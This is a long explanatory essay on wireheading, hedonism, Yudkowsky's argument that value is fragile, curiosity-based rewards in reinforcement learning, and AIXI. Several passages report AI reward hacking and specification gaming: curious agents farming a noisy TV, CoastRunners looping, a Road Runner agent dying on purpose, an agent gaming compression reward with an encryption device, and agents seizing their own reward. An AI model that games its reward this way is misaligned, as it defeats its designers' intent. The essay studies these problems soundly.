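A hedonist can point out that anyone in severe pain knows it is bad without needing a theory, and that knowledge or friendship would seem to be worth little in a world where nobody felt anything. The hedonist can also explain people's recoil from a life of electrodes by their experience of drugs, which wear off and lead addicts to neglect their children. If the bliss were safe and permanent, it is hard to say who would be worse off. When Yudkowsky asked on the blog Overcoming Bias whether brains wired for maximum happiness were really the fulfilment of humanity's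 potential, one commenter replied, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, he also urges readers not to reflexively dismiss lasting bliss. The review describes safe wireheading as the worst possible outcome in a well-run utopia, available to anyone who could find nothing better to do.

David Pearce, a British philosopher who has argued since the 1990s for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, distinguishes two hedonist futures. In one, a *utilitronium shockwave* converts all available matter into whatever feels best. In the other, people live on *gradients of bliss*, where their moods still rise and fall but always feel better than the best moments of life today. A woman living this way would still enjoy some books more than others and feel a little less wonderful when a friend was in trouble. Her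 feelings could therefore still guide her, whereas uniform bliss would leave her with no reason to do anything.

Gradients therefore avoid the most common complaint about wireheading, that it turns people into passive addicts. They are also harder to justify on purely hedonist grounds, because if only the amount of pleasure counts and the shockwave produces more of it, the books and the friend are a waste of matter.

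Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) adds a practical argument that abolishing suffering would make human extinction less likely, because people who were happy by nature would be unable even to imagine using a doomsday weapon. That may be true of weapons used out of despair or revenge, but a laboratory run by happy people could still have an accident.

A second essay on the same site, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, challenges the premise of the smiley-face story. It argues that a machine without feelings might fill the universe with pleasure or pain without knowing the difference, whereas a superintelligence that felt both would care about them wherever they occurred. The weak step is from feeling one's own pain to caring about everyone's, since human torturers know from experience what pain is like and still inflict it.

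A hedonist machine would also have to find out what pleasure is. Berridge's experiments suggest that electrodes in the wrong place might produce endless wanting with little enjoyment. *Wireheading Done Right* distinguishes the fast euphoria of stimulants or anticipation from the slow euphoria of opioids or a hug, and both from a spiritual kind. Any machine that maximised a single number would need to weight these kinds against each other. If its designers got the weights wrong, the number would be a failed proxy for pleasure even by a hedonist's standards.

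### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you chose in advance. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, unaware of the tank and believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

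Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. They want to write a novel, not just feel as though they had, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. If only experience mattered, the machine would be the better choice, so a considered refusal suggests that something else matters too.

Philosophers have since tested whether people refuse to plug in for Nozick's reasons. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their present lives were the simulation and that they could leave. When told that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When told that they were really rich artists in Monaco, only about half chose to leave. If people cared above all about reality, more should have left.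 De Brigard concluded that much of the reluctance to plug in is *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever life one already has.

Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), tried to remove this bias. When he put a version of Nozick's question to students, only about one in six said they would connect to the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and now had to choose one for good. Slightly more than half thought the stranger should choose the machine.

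These results weaken the simple argument, because the usual refusal depends partly on how the question is put. They don't show that hedonism is true. Large minorities still chose reality after the bias was reduced, and if pleasure were all that people valued, nobody should have left the simulation for an uncertain life outside. But the surveys measure what people choose, and a hedonist can reply that people often choose things that are bad for them.

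Hibbard first made happiness a machine's basic value but later came to agree with Nozick. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) hopes that people will use superintelligent machines to find meaning in scientific discovery rather than pursue "a hedonistic dead end".

Nozick's machine is much more appealing than Bostrom's recorded minute because it supplies a lifetime of varied experience, in which users seem to make real friends and write novels. Someone who would gladly plug into it could still refuse to live the same minute for ever.

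## A mind without boredom and the endlessly replayed level

Yudkowsky uses *boredom* to name the value that makes people refuse to live the same minute for ever. He mainly means the preference behind the dull feeling, which is people's desire to keep learning new things for its own sake. In his January 2009 blog post *In Praise of Boredom*, he listed boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and thought that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value.

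His example of repetition that ought to bore us is playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time. Changing the colour of a few pixels each round would not help. The same post describes an alien civilisation that lacks our preference for variety and replays its most exciting level for ever. Machines without feelings may do the drudgery of looking for a better level.

*Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky published later the same month, gives the same fault to a mind that otherwise wants nearly everything people want. Because it lacks boredom, it replays one highly optimised experience for the rest of time, everywhere it can reach. He returned to the idea about two years later in an interview, announced in *My hour-long interview with Yudkowsky on “Becoming a Rationalist”*, where he described an AI that takes stars apart for raw material and builds civilisations of minds that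 all live through the same exciting moment again and again. He granted that the moment would be well worth having once.

These stories can play out without anyone suffering or wanting to stop, so if something is wrong with such a future, it is wrong by the standards of people outside it.

### Which repetitions should bore us

People breathe about 20,000 times a day without getting bored, so Yudkowsky needs a rule that excludes the replayed level but allows breathing. He sorts activities by how general they are.

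| Level | Examples | Should repetition bore us? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Breathing, cell division, obeying the laws of physics | No, because it is unavoidable and supports everything else |
| Middle | A game level, a puzzle | Yes, once it has nothing left to teach |
| Highest | Learning from evidence, caring about minds | No, because it leaves room for endless variety and is part of who we are |

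Boredom can apply at too abstract a level. Yudkowsky gives the example of a physicist who tires of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence and decides to believe whatever she reads on an anonymous message board. He also imagines a conscious version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Every game seems new to it until it sees its own program, which runs the same position evaluator and sorting routine on every move. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that fully understanding intelligence would spoil all novelty for him in this way. He doesn't predict it, because he already understands roughly how learning works and hasn't tired of it.

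The chess player's case shows that whether an activity counts as repetition depends on how finely one describes it. Aliens who counted a new shade of pixel as a new game would never be bored, and their civilisation would look as dull to us as one that replayed a single level. If they bored much more easily than we do, they would drop each game before they got good at it, and their civilisation would look chaotic to us. Yudkowsky therefore wants to protect a particular threshold for boredom between these two, and a machine told only to avoid repetition could set it too high or too low.

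Commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested the simpler rule that people don't get bored with what they do only as a means to something else. This covers breathing, jumping in Mario and the mechanics of thought, so one exemption replaces two. But by this rule, a player who replays a whole level only as a means to excitement should never tire of it. Yudkowsky's own rule is meant to describe how boredom ought to work in the long run, not the feeling people have now, which he thinks probably responds to things like predictability and effort.

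### When exploring stops paying

The argument from a missing taste for novelty to a nearly worthless future has four steps:

1. An agent that maximises efficiently explores only while it expects exploring to pay.
2. After that, it repeats the best thing it has found.
3. People value novelty for its own sake, as well as for the better things it leads to.
4. A future that kept every human value except this one would therefore lose most of its worth.

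Some invented numbers show how the second step works. The best known level is worth 10 points of enjoyment a play. A search for a better one takes as long as 100 plays and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a level worth 11. If the agent has time for N more plays and never searches, it gets 10N points. If it searches once, it has N − 100 plays left, worth an average of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 11 = 10.01 points each. Searching is better only if

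10.01 × (N − 100) > 10N

which means that N must be greater than 100,100.

| Plays remaining | Points without a search | Expected points with one search | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,099 | −901 |
| 100,100 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,008,999 | 8,999 |

With a million plays left, the agent should keep searching until it succeeds. That takes 100 searches on average, or 10,000 plays, so about 99 per cent of its time is left for the new level. Suppose the next improvement, to 12 points, is ten times as hard to find. Looking for it pays only with more than about 1.1 million plays left, so the agent settles for 11. In general, if a search costs c plays and has a chance p of adding g points to a level worth v, it pays only while

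N > c × (1 + v / pg)

Discounting has much the same effect as a short future. Even with endless time, an agent finds the first search worthwhile only if its discount factor is above about 0.99999.

A superintelligence might have far more than a million plays ahead of it. If it had 10⁴⁰, and each further point of enjoyment were ten times as hard to find as the last, it would make 35 improvements and then stop searching. It would spend its remaining plays, nearly 99 per cent of the total, on the thirty-sixth level.

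This result depends on improvements becoming harder to find. If each one stayed as easy to find as the first, an agent with a very long future would spend about half of it searching before settling on a method. Yudkowsky assumes diminishing returns when he describes a *paperclip maximiser*, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It puts a lot of thought into efficient methods at the start, less as it finds fewer improvements, and then keeps repeating its best method. He also wondered whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to benefit from anything new.

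### Boredom as a means and as an end

Tim Tyler, who wrote *The Wirehead Problem*, thinks that any goal-directed agent needs boredom. To search a large space efficiently, an agent has to avoid going back to the same places, and boredom keeps it from doing so. On his account, Yudkowsky's maximiser stops getting bored only because it has nothing left to search.

Tyler is right about agents that are still searching, but the agent in the worked example stops searching earlier than he suggests. It leaves a level worth 12 undiscovered because searching for it would lose more than finding it would gain. Yudkowsky replied that an ideal decision maker would have a kind of boredom as a means to its goals, but that this kind leads to a future people would regard as worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had asserted this without much argument. Given diminishing returns, the arithmetic supports the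 claim that the agent would end up repeating itself, but it can't show that the repetition would be worthless.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes behaving curiously from caring about curiosity for its own sake, as people do. Tyler's argument blurs the two. An AI will probably have to behave curiously to get anything done, but it doesn't follow that it will care about curiosity itself. It can estimate what a piece of information is worth and collect it whenever that justifies the effort, as the agent in the example did. It may not even need to try things out, if it can work out the answer by thinking. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that AIs would inevitably value novelty and variety, which it describes as a common argument for rushing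 to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's own account of human boredom, though, allows that a trained system could value novelty. He thinks evolution gave people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and that they now explore for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Training might similarly turn exploring from a useful habit into a goal in itself, though what counts as new to the system might differ from what counts as new to people.

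### Rivals that keep looking

One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that competition would stop any mind from settling into a loop, because a mind that relied on the best method it already knew would lose to a rival that kept learning. The reader compared animals that tolerate very monotonous lives, such as spiders, sea urchins and most fish, with animals that suffer from monotony, such as parrots, dogs and cats. Those that suffer are mostly long-lived, have few young and face changing conditions, so they depend on learning. Because intelligent competitors keep changing one another's surroundings, the reader expected boredom to last as long as the competition did.

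The evidence from animals is weak, since the reader mostly judged which animals tolerate boredom by how little they move. The argument about competition is better, but it supports exploration only where exploring helps a mind to win. Two rival civilisations might race to invent better engines while everybody in both replayed the same level every evening. The reader also accepted that the argument doesn't apply to a single AI that has outgrown all its rivals, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

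### Do people want novelty?

Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, doubted the third step. He asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He argued that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. In his view, they want a new car every year or a promotion every two years as a sign of status, and don't expect to learn anything from it.

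Other readers answered that these lives look repetitive only from a distance. These people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema, and they would probably find a world as unchanging as a game level unbearable. One reader suggested that people hold learning as an ideal when they think about life in general, but that it has less effect on what they do from day to day. That would explain Hanson's observation, but it would also mean that learning matters less to most people than Yudkowsky thinks.

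Players who stick to one game are a more direct test. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* contrasted people who have a lot of fun playing Mario Kart, a racing game, thousands of times with people who must have each new Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. Plenty of bowlers never tire of bowling, which is also very simple. But no two Mario Kart races are identical, and a bowler can keep improving for decades, so by Yudkowsky's definition both still have something to learn and are not quite counterexamples. A true counterexample would be a player who had completely mastered a level and was content to repeat it for ever, but no human lives long enough to become one.

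Another commenter observed that interest in old pleasures returns after a break. Strawberries eaten every six months may never be as good as the first time, but they don't obviously get worse each time. If most pleasures work this way, people may not need endless novelty. They might be satisfied with a few thousand good levels in rotation, each returning just as they began to miss it. This future would still be repetitive, but it would look much less bleak than one with a single level.

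The commenter who compared the games also raised a question of fairness. Simple pleasures use far less energy than increasingly complex ones, so if the two kinds of player split the available resources equally, the Mario Kart players could enjoy their game for much longer. With an equal split, nobody would have to decide which group is right about boredom, but this would work only if whoever runs the future cares about both groups.

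### Does a second identical play add anything?

Even if everyone values novelty for its own sake, the fourth step needs further support. A future without novelty would lack something, but it could still be very good, since the players enjoy the level every time. It loses most of its worth only if the later plays are worth very little. That could be because an exact repeat creates no new experience, or because it creates one that adds no value.

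Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argued that exact repeats create new experience. He asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He called the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and gave several reasons for preferring Duplication.

- **Pain:** if copies share one experience, copying a brain in agony does no further harm. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere.
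- **An infinite universe:** in such a universe, which current physics makes quite likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure at all.
- **Evidence:** astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers somewhere will wrongly measure 3.1 degrees. We can trust our own reading because correct readings are far more common, but under Unification each exact experience exists only once, so there would be as many wrong ones as right ones.

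Under Unification, a brain could also lose its experience for a moment because it had entered a state that some other brain was in millions of years ago. This odd consequence is the most relevant to the replayed level, where the copies follow one another in time. If Bostrom is right, each identical play is a separate experience, even the thousandth.

His view makes the number of experiences depend on details the players could never notice. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and splits every wire and component lengthwise. The halves remain one computer with one stream of experience until insulation stops current from crossing between them, which makes them two computers with two streams, even though every signal is the same as before. A machine that maximised the amount of enjoyment would therefore have a reason to add insulation.

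Counting experiences doesn't settle what they are worth. In *Duplicating the Universe* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a god who watches the whole history of the universe, decides that it was good on the whole, and plays it again. On what he calls the *summative* view, the replay doubles the world's goodness. On the *indifference* view, it adds nothing, provided that nobody remembers the first run. An intermediate view is that each repeat counts for a little less than the one before. The choice of view makes an enormous difference to a civilisation with a million plays, which can either play the best level, worth 10, every time or play a million different levels worth less on average, say 8.

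| How repeats count | Best level a million times | A million different levels |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts in full | 10 million | 8 million |
| Each counts 90 per cent as much as the last | 100 | 8 million |
| Repeats add nothing | 10 | 8 million |

The civilisation without boredom has made the better choice on the first view, but on the other two it has given up nearly everything of value. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends more on whether repeats lose their value than on whether people like novelty.

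The philosopher Ben Bramble defends something close to the indifference view for a single life. He is a hedonist, but he holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) replies with a dilemma about pain. If repeated pains count and repeated pleasures do not, the theory is implausibly asymmetric. If neither counts, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good as one of eternal suffering, because once someone has had every kind of pleasure and pain, repeating either makes no difference to how well her life goes.

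The same dilemma applies to the replayed level. Few people would say that a recorded minute of torture stops mattering after the first play, so anyone who dismisses the thousandth minute of joy has to explain why the thousandth minute of agony is different. One answer is that pain is bad at the moment somebody feels it, whereas much of the good in a life comes from how its parts fit together, which a loop can't provide. This is reasonable, but it implies only that the loop is worth less than a varied life, not that it is worthless.

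In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) recommends celebrating the possibility of a cosmos that repeats for ever. According to his earlier *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), someone who lives for ever must either repeat experiences without remembering them or go on to ever stranger ones. After enough strangeness, it may no longer be reasonable to regard the being who has those experiences as you, or to care about its future more than a stranger's. If so, a taste for novelty can delay repetition for a very long time, but a recognisably human mind can't avoid it for ever.

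### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky uses the missing boredom to argue more broadly that human value is *fragile*, meaning that losing a single part can ruin the whole. *Value is Fragile* gives two more examples. One is a mind that has become its own experience machine, and only feels as if it has made discoveries and helped friends. The other is a mind that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He claims that more than one part of human value is essential in this way, but doesn't claim that every part is.

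He also answers readers who think it narrow-minded to want the future to share human values. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't begin to understand, but he thinks that future will happen only if something in charge wants it. Most goals don't include it, and pursuing them to the limit would leave something dull.

How much a future without boredom loses depends on how the parts of value combine. If value is the sum of ten equal parts, and boredom is one of them, that future loses a tenth of its value, but if the parts are multiplied together, it loses all of it. Multiplication is plausible for consciousness, since an otherwise enjoyable life seems to be worth nothing if nobody is conscious to enjoy it. It is less plausible for boredom, because the minds replaying the same level do enjoy themselves.

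The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He notes Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of small difference. Deleting boredom removes one value from a list, whereas a machine that learned its values from examples might get all of them slightly wrong and none completely wrong. Carlsmith says the closest he has found to a general argument is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If a faulty goal becomes completely unrelated to human value under extreme optimisation, the future that best meets that goal will be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter. He doesn't think this proves that a goal has to be exactly right, since someone would first have to explain when and why the two become unrelated.

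Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument seems to apply to people too. Some of his friends would be happy for the future to repeat its best experiences, or for everyone to live in experience machines. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they ran the future, which makes them little better than paperclip maximisers. They might come to agree with Yudkowsky after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls that a convenient, undefended assumption. Even two hedonists might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would regard the other's ideal universe as wasted. Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, not even a later self who has read another book.

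Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a future far better than paperclips, which suggests that a future can be valuable despite some differences. Anyone who agrees with him about people needs a reason to be sure that an AI's differences would leave the future without value.

In later work, Carlsmith looks for conditions that would make value less fragile. Not every goal demands all available resources. An AI that wants at least one paperclip can make it and leave everything else alone. An AI that cares even slightly about what others want might also leave them a good deal. If the civilisation with the replayed level set aside 1 per cent of its galaxies for people who like variety, those people would have far more than they have today. Dividing the future among many AIs with different goals might not help, though, if one filled its share with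 paperclips and another with staples. Carlsmith also warns against putting too much weight on how dull paperclips are, because variety alone isn't enough to make a future valuable. Neither the digits of pi nor random static settles into a repeating pattern, but a universe full of either would be worth no more to us than one full of paperclips.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, revived the dispute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who were also defending their own work on AI, replied with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which treats the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair when applied to the replayed level, because no experiment today can show what a mind with 10⁴⁰ plays ahead of it would do. Researchers can still use small programs to test parts of the argument, such as whether a built-in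 preference for novelty keeps an agent exploring.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* also lists a later essay by Carlsmith, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, among the critiques of the book. Whether an AI needs something like human boredom depends on how much it decides for people. If it decides how everyone will live, it has to value variety on their behalf, or at least respect their wish for it. It can lack boredom altogether if it leaves those decisions to people, since they can stop playing a level when they get tired of it.

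## Rewarding novelty in place of points

If a looping agent lacks boredom, its designers could try building boredom into its reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, has worked on such rewards since 1990. His agents earn reward for learning something new about their surroundings, regardless of the game's score. Researchers call this kind of reward *intrinsic*, because the agent's own software generates it, and call the points from a game *extrinsic*.

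### Reward for error and reward for improvement

Intrinsic rewards often depend on a *predictor*, the part of the agent that guesses what it will see next. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, explains that his first design rewarded the agent whenever its predictor was wrong. He had assumed, optimistically, that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve. In 1991 he proposed rewarding the improvement itself. In its simplest form,

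reward = error before learning − error after learning

The agent has to measure both errors on the same observations. Otherwise it could earn reward just by moving somewhere easier to predict.

Suppose an agent can replay a level it has mastered, watch tosses of a fair coin, or play a new level. Suppose also that its prediction error on the new level starts at 80 and halves with each round of learning. Its error for a coin toss is 100 times the square of the gap between the predicted chance of heads and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. If the agent starts by giving heads an 80 per cent chance, its average error is 34. Once it learns that the coin is fair, the average falls to 25, which is the lowest any predictor can achieve.

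| Round | Mastered level, either reward | Coin, reward for improvement | Coin, reward for error | New level, reward for improvement | New level, reward for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 34 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

An agent rewarded for improvement has no reason to watch the coin after the first round. The new level rewards it for longer, but the total reward can never exceed 80, the error it started with. An agent rewarded for error gets more reward from the third round on by watching the coin instead of playing the new level, and it then has no reason to stop watching.

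In a real system, prediction errors on noise fluctuate, so a chance run of low errors can look like progress. Schmidhuber's 1991 system had a second network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change in the long run. Noise produced widely varying signals but changed the predictor little overall, and the second network could learn this.

### Games played without points

Prediction error is easy to use on a large scale. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used it to train agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended. They still outscored a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the predictor represented the screen.

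In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated during play. Running out of lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore learned to keep playing, and scored points along the way. Agents generally avoided dying because it sent them back to a familiar start. The Road Runner agent that died on purpose to repeat Level 1 had the opposite incentive.

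In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers make games that keep showing players something new as they advance. Novelty is then a good proxy for points only in games designed that way. In some Atari games, curious agents did worse than random ones.

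Curiosity can also help when a game has points but the agent rarely finds any. Burda and colleagues added a small curiosity bonus to the score in five Atari games of this kind, and the agents did better in four. In Montezuma's Revenge, another such game, earlier researchers had achieved the best results of the time with a different bonus, which rewarded the agent for reaching states it had rarely visited. That kind of bonus needs a rule for when two screens count as the same state.

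### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues didn't see random noise distract their agents in these games, so they built a test for it in a virtual maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room farthest from the start. The only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that point alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

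The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Since the agent couldn't predict the next picture, it could produce a prediction error at any time by changing the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues note that an agent that controls a source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress. This is specification gaming, not wireheading, because the reward works as written.

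*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews attempts to solve the problem. One is to have the predictor ignore anything the agent can't affect, but this fails if the agent holds the remote control. The first solution, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, was to reward errors that shrink over time. Researchers are still developing practical versions of this idea. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a reward based on cumulative improvement in prediction and tests it on a 30-by-30 grid where half the squares show random pictures.

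### Boredom as devaluation

*Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) presents an algorithm that models boredom explicitly. The algorithm is based on *devaluation*, the way food loses its value to an animal that has eaten enough. Information likewise loses its value to the agent once the agent has absorbed it.

The paper compares the algorithm to a child throwing a ball for a dog. One network, the child, receives the agent's chosen action as input and predicts the result. A second network, the dog, predicts the result without that input. The gap between the two predictions shrinks as the second network learns what the agent usually does, and the agent earns reward each time the gap shrinks. Once the dog can anticipate every throw, the reward stops, and the child has to try something new to earn more.

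Yu and colleagues tested this in a simulated square, where one point pulled the agent in and others pushed it away. Each agent explored for 30,000 steps and learned to predict the effects of its actions. The researchers then trained the predictor further on the data the agent had collected and measured its error on a separate, evenly sampled set. They ran each version 128 times.

| What guided the agent's exploration | Final prediction error |
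|---|---|
| Boredom | 1.24% |
| Ordinary learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards drawn at random from the boredom agent's records for the same time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards with a fixed average of zero | 1.63% |
| Nothing (random movement) | 22.1% |

The boredom agent did best, but only by a small margin. The agents in the third row did nearly as well with rewards unrelated to what they had just learned, which is awkward for the theory. The simulator contained no randomness, so the experiment could not show whether this form of boredom protects an agent from a noisy television.

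### Fun as progress in compression

Rewarding improvement in prediction has a loophole. An agent with enough memory could record a thousand coin tosses and then "predict" those same tosses perfectly, which would count as a large improvement. Schmidhuber's later theory closes this loophole by measuring compression. Let C(p) be the number of bits in a program p that can reproduce everything the agent has observed so far. The reward for finding a better program is

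reward = C(old program) − C(new program)

A program that has memorised a thousand coin tosses needs a thousand bits to store them, so it saves no space and the agent earns no reward. An agent that sits in the dark earns no reward either, because its history is already easy to describe. The agent earns reward only from patterns that it can learn but hasn't learned yet.

Schmidhuber applies this to science, art and play. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that replaces many separate records of falling objects. A listener choosing a song won't want one she has just heard ten times, or one so strange that she can find no pattern in it. When Schmidhuber taught himself to juggle three balls, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. He later called the idea a theory of fun, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*.

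Much of his evidence is anecdotal, and he proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy themselves most when their predictions are improving fastest. But the theory explains why endlessly replaying a level is dull. Once a learner has mastered the level, their predictions can't improve further, even if its pixels change colour at random. The theory also doesn't require a fixed threshold for novelty, because how much is enough depends on what the learner already knows.

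### Puzzles made to order

Schmidhuber presented his ideas at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The New Atlantis, reporting from the event, found his claim thought-provoking but called it "a great example of metaphor gone awry". Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, raised a different objection. He recounts it in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He told Schmidhuber that science does help to compress observations, but that a machine could achieve much more compression by building a device that encrypts a simple stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key.

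Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 128-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the agent has to store every bit. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace the bits with a short instruction to encrypt a million ones with that key. It saves nearly a million bits and earns nearly a million points of reward. The device then picks another key and starts again. Even if the agent knows how the device works, it can't compress the next stream until it gets the new key.

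This is close to the best that any such agent can do. It can only save bits that have entered its history, so its lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits it takes in. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, the device would earn an agent nearly 100,000 points a second. An agent doing ordinary science would earn less, because much of what a scientist observes is noise or already familiar.

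For a person, the second encrypted stream would be as dull as the same game level in new colours. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) makes the general point that some things are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition but not to people. Compression progress is a proxy for what people enjoy about discovery, and the encryption device, like the lagoon in the boat-racing game, lets an agent increase the proxy without making discoveries people would enjoy.

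The obvious fixes create new problems. The agent is rewarded for every bit it saves but not penalized for the bits it adds to its history. One fix would be to penalize those too, so that the agent lost a million points when the stream arrived and regained slightly fewer when it got the key. But the intermediate terms would then cancel, as in potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the agent's total reward would depend only on how simple its history was at the end, so its best policy would be to sit in the dark. Another fix would be to ignore patterns the agent itself had created. That would exclude the encryption device, but also painting and juggling, which Schmidhuber wants the theory to explain.

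### Curiosity as an aid

Yudkowsky's objection applies to compression progress as a machine's only goal. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber presented it at the summit as all that anyone would need to program into an advanced AI. *Driven by Compression Progress* is more modest, treating curiosity as a built-in aid for agents with limited computing power and few external rewards. It says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by others, and it sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm.

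Curiosity has worked as an aid, but it doesn't reliably prevent loops. If the agent's reward is the game's points plus a bonus for learning, the bonus disappears once the agent has learned all it can, and only the points are left. The boat in CoastRunners might explore the whole course, master it and then go back to the lagoon. Curiosity is more likely to help the Road Runner agent, which repeated Level 1 only because it lacked practice on Level 2.

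Designers could make the bonus for variety permanent, but they would then have to say which kinds of variety count. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) discusses asking a language model to decide. The OMNI framework uses language models to pick tasks that people would find new and worthwhile, on the grounds that the models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from text.

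Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but they want a criterion for systems that improve themselves without human help, such as a language model trained on data it has generated. Such a system may learn nothing from material that would teach a person something, and they say that current language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. They would rather the system estimated this from its own record of progress. In their mathematical model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and the results of experiments on three very simple kinds of computer fit this prediction. A system could use such a rule to decide when to drop a problem, before spending much effort on it.

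If the aim is a future that people would find worth living in, human taste is an advantage. A language model would probably recognise the thousandth encrypted stream as more of the same, but a formula for compression progress can't. The model's judgement would still be a learned proxy, however, and a superintelligence could exploit it.

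## Formal agents that take over their own reward

A designer can judge an agent by a score, a formula for how much it learns or a language model's ratings, but the agent always receives its reward as a number. An agent that could set this number itself wouldn't have to meet the designer's criterion. Theorists have asked what an ideal reward-maximiser would do if it could set its own reward. They assume unlimited computing power, so that poor learning or planning can't explain the result.

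### AIXI

The standard model of an ideal reward-maximiser is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 at IDSIA, the laboratory where Schmidhuber worked on curiosity. AIXI is a mathematical definition that cannot be run as a program. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its world as taking turns. The agent acts, and the world returns a reward and an observation, such as a camera image.

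AIXI assumes only that some computer program could produce its world. At each turn it considers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far. It learns by discarding programs that get any part of this history wrong. A program q of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^−ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight, and simpler worlds count as more likely.

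Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the decision rule in one line. For an agent that lives for m turns, the action at turn k, without the subscripts on the sums and maximums, is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sum on the right adds up the weights of the programs that fit both the past and one imagined future. The sums on the left run over everything the agent might observe at each turn, and the maximums between them represent its future choices, each assumed to be the best available. AIXI takes the action that leads to the most total reward on average across all the worlds that fit its experience.

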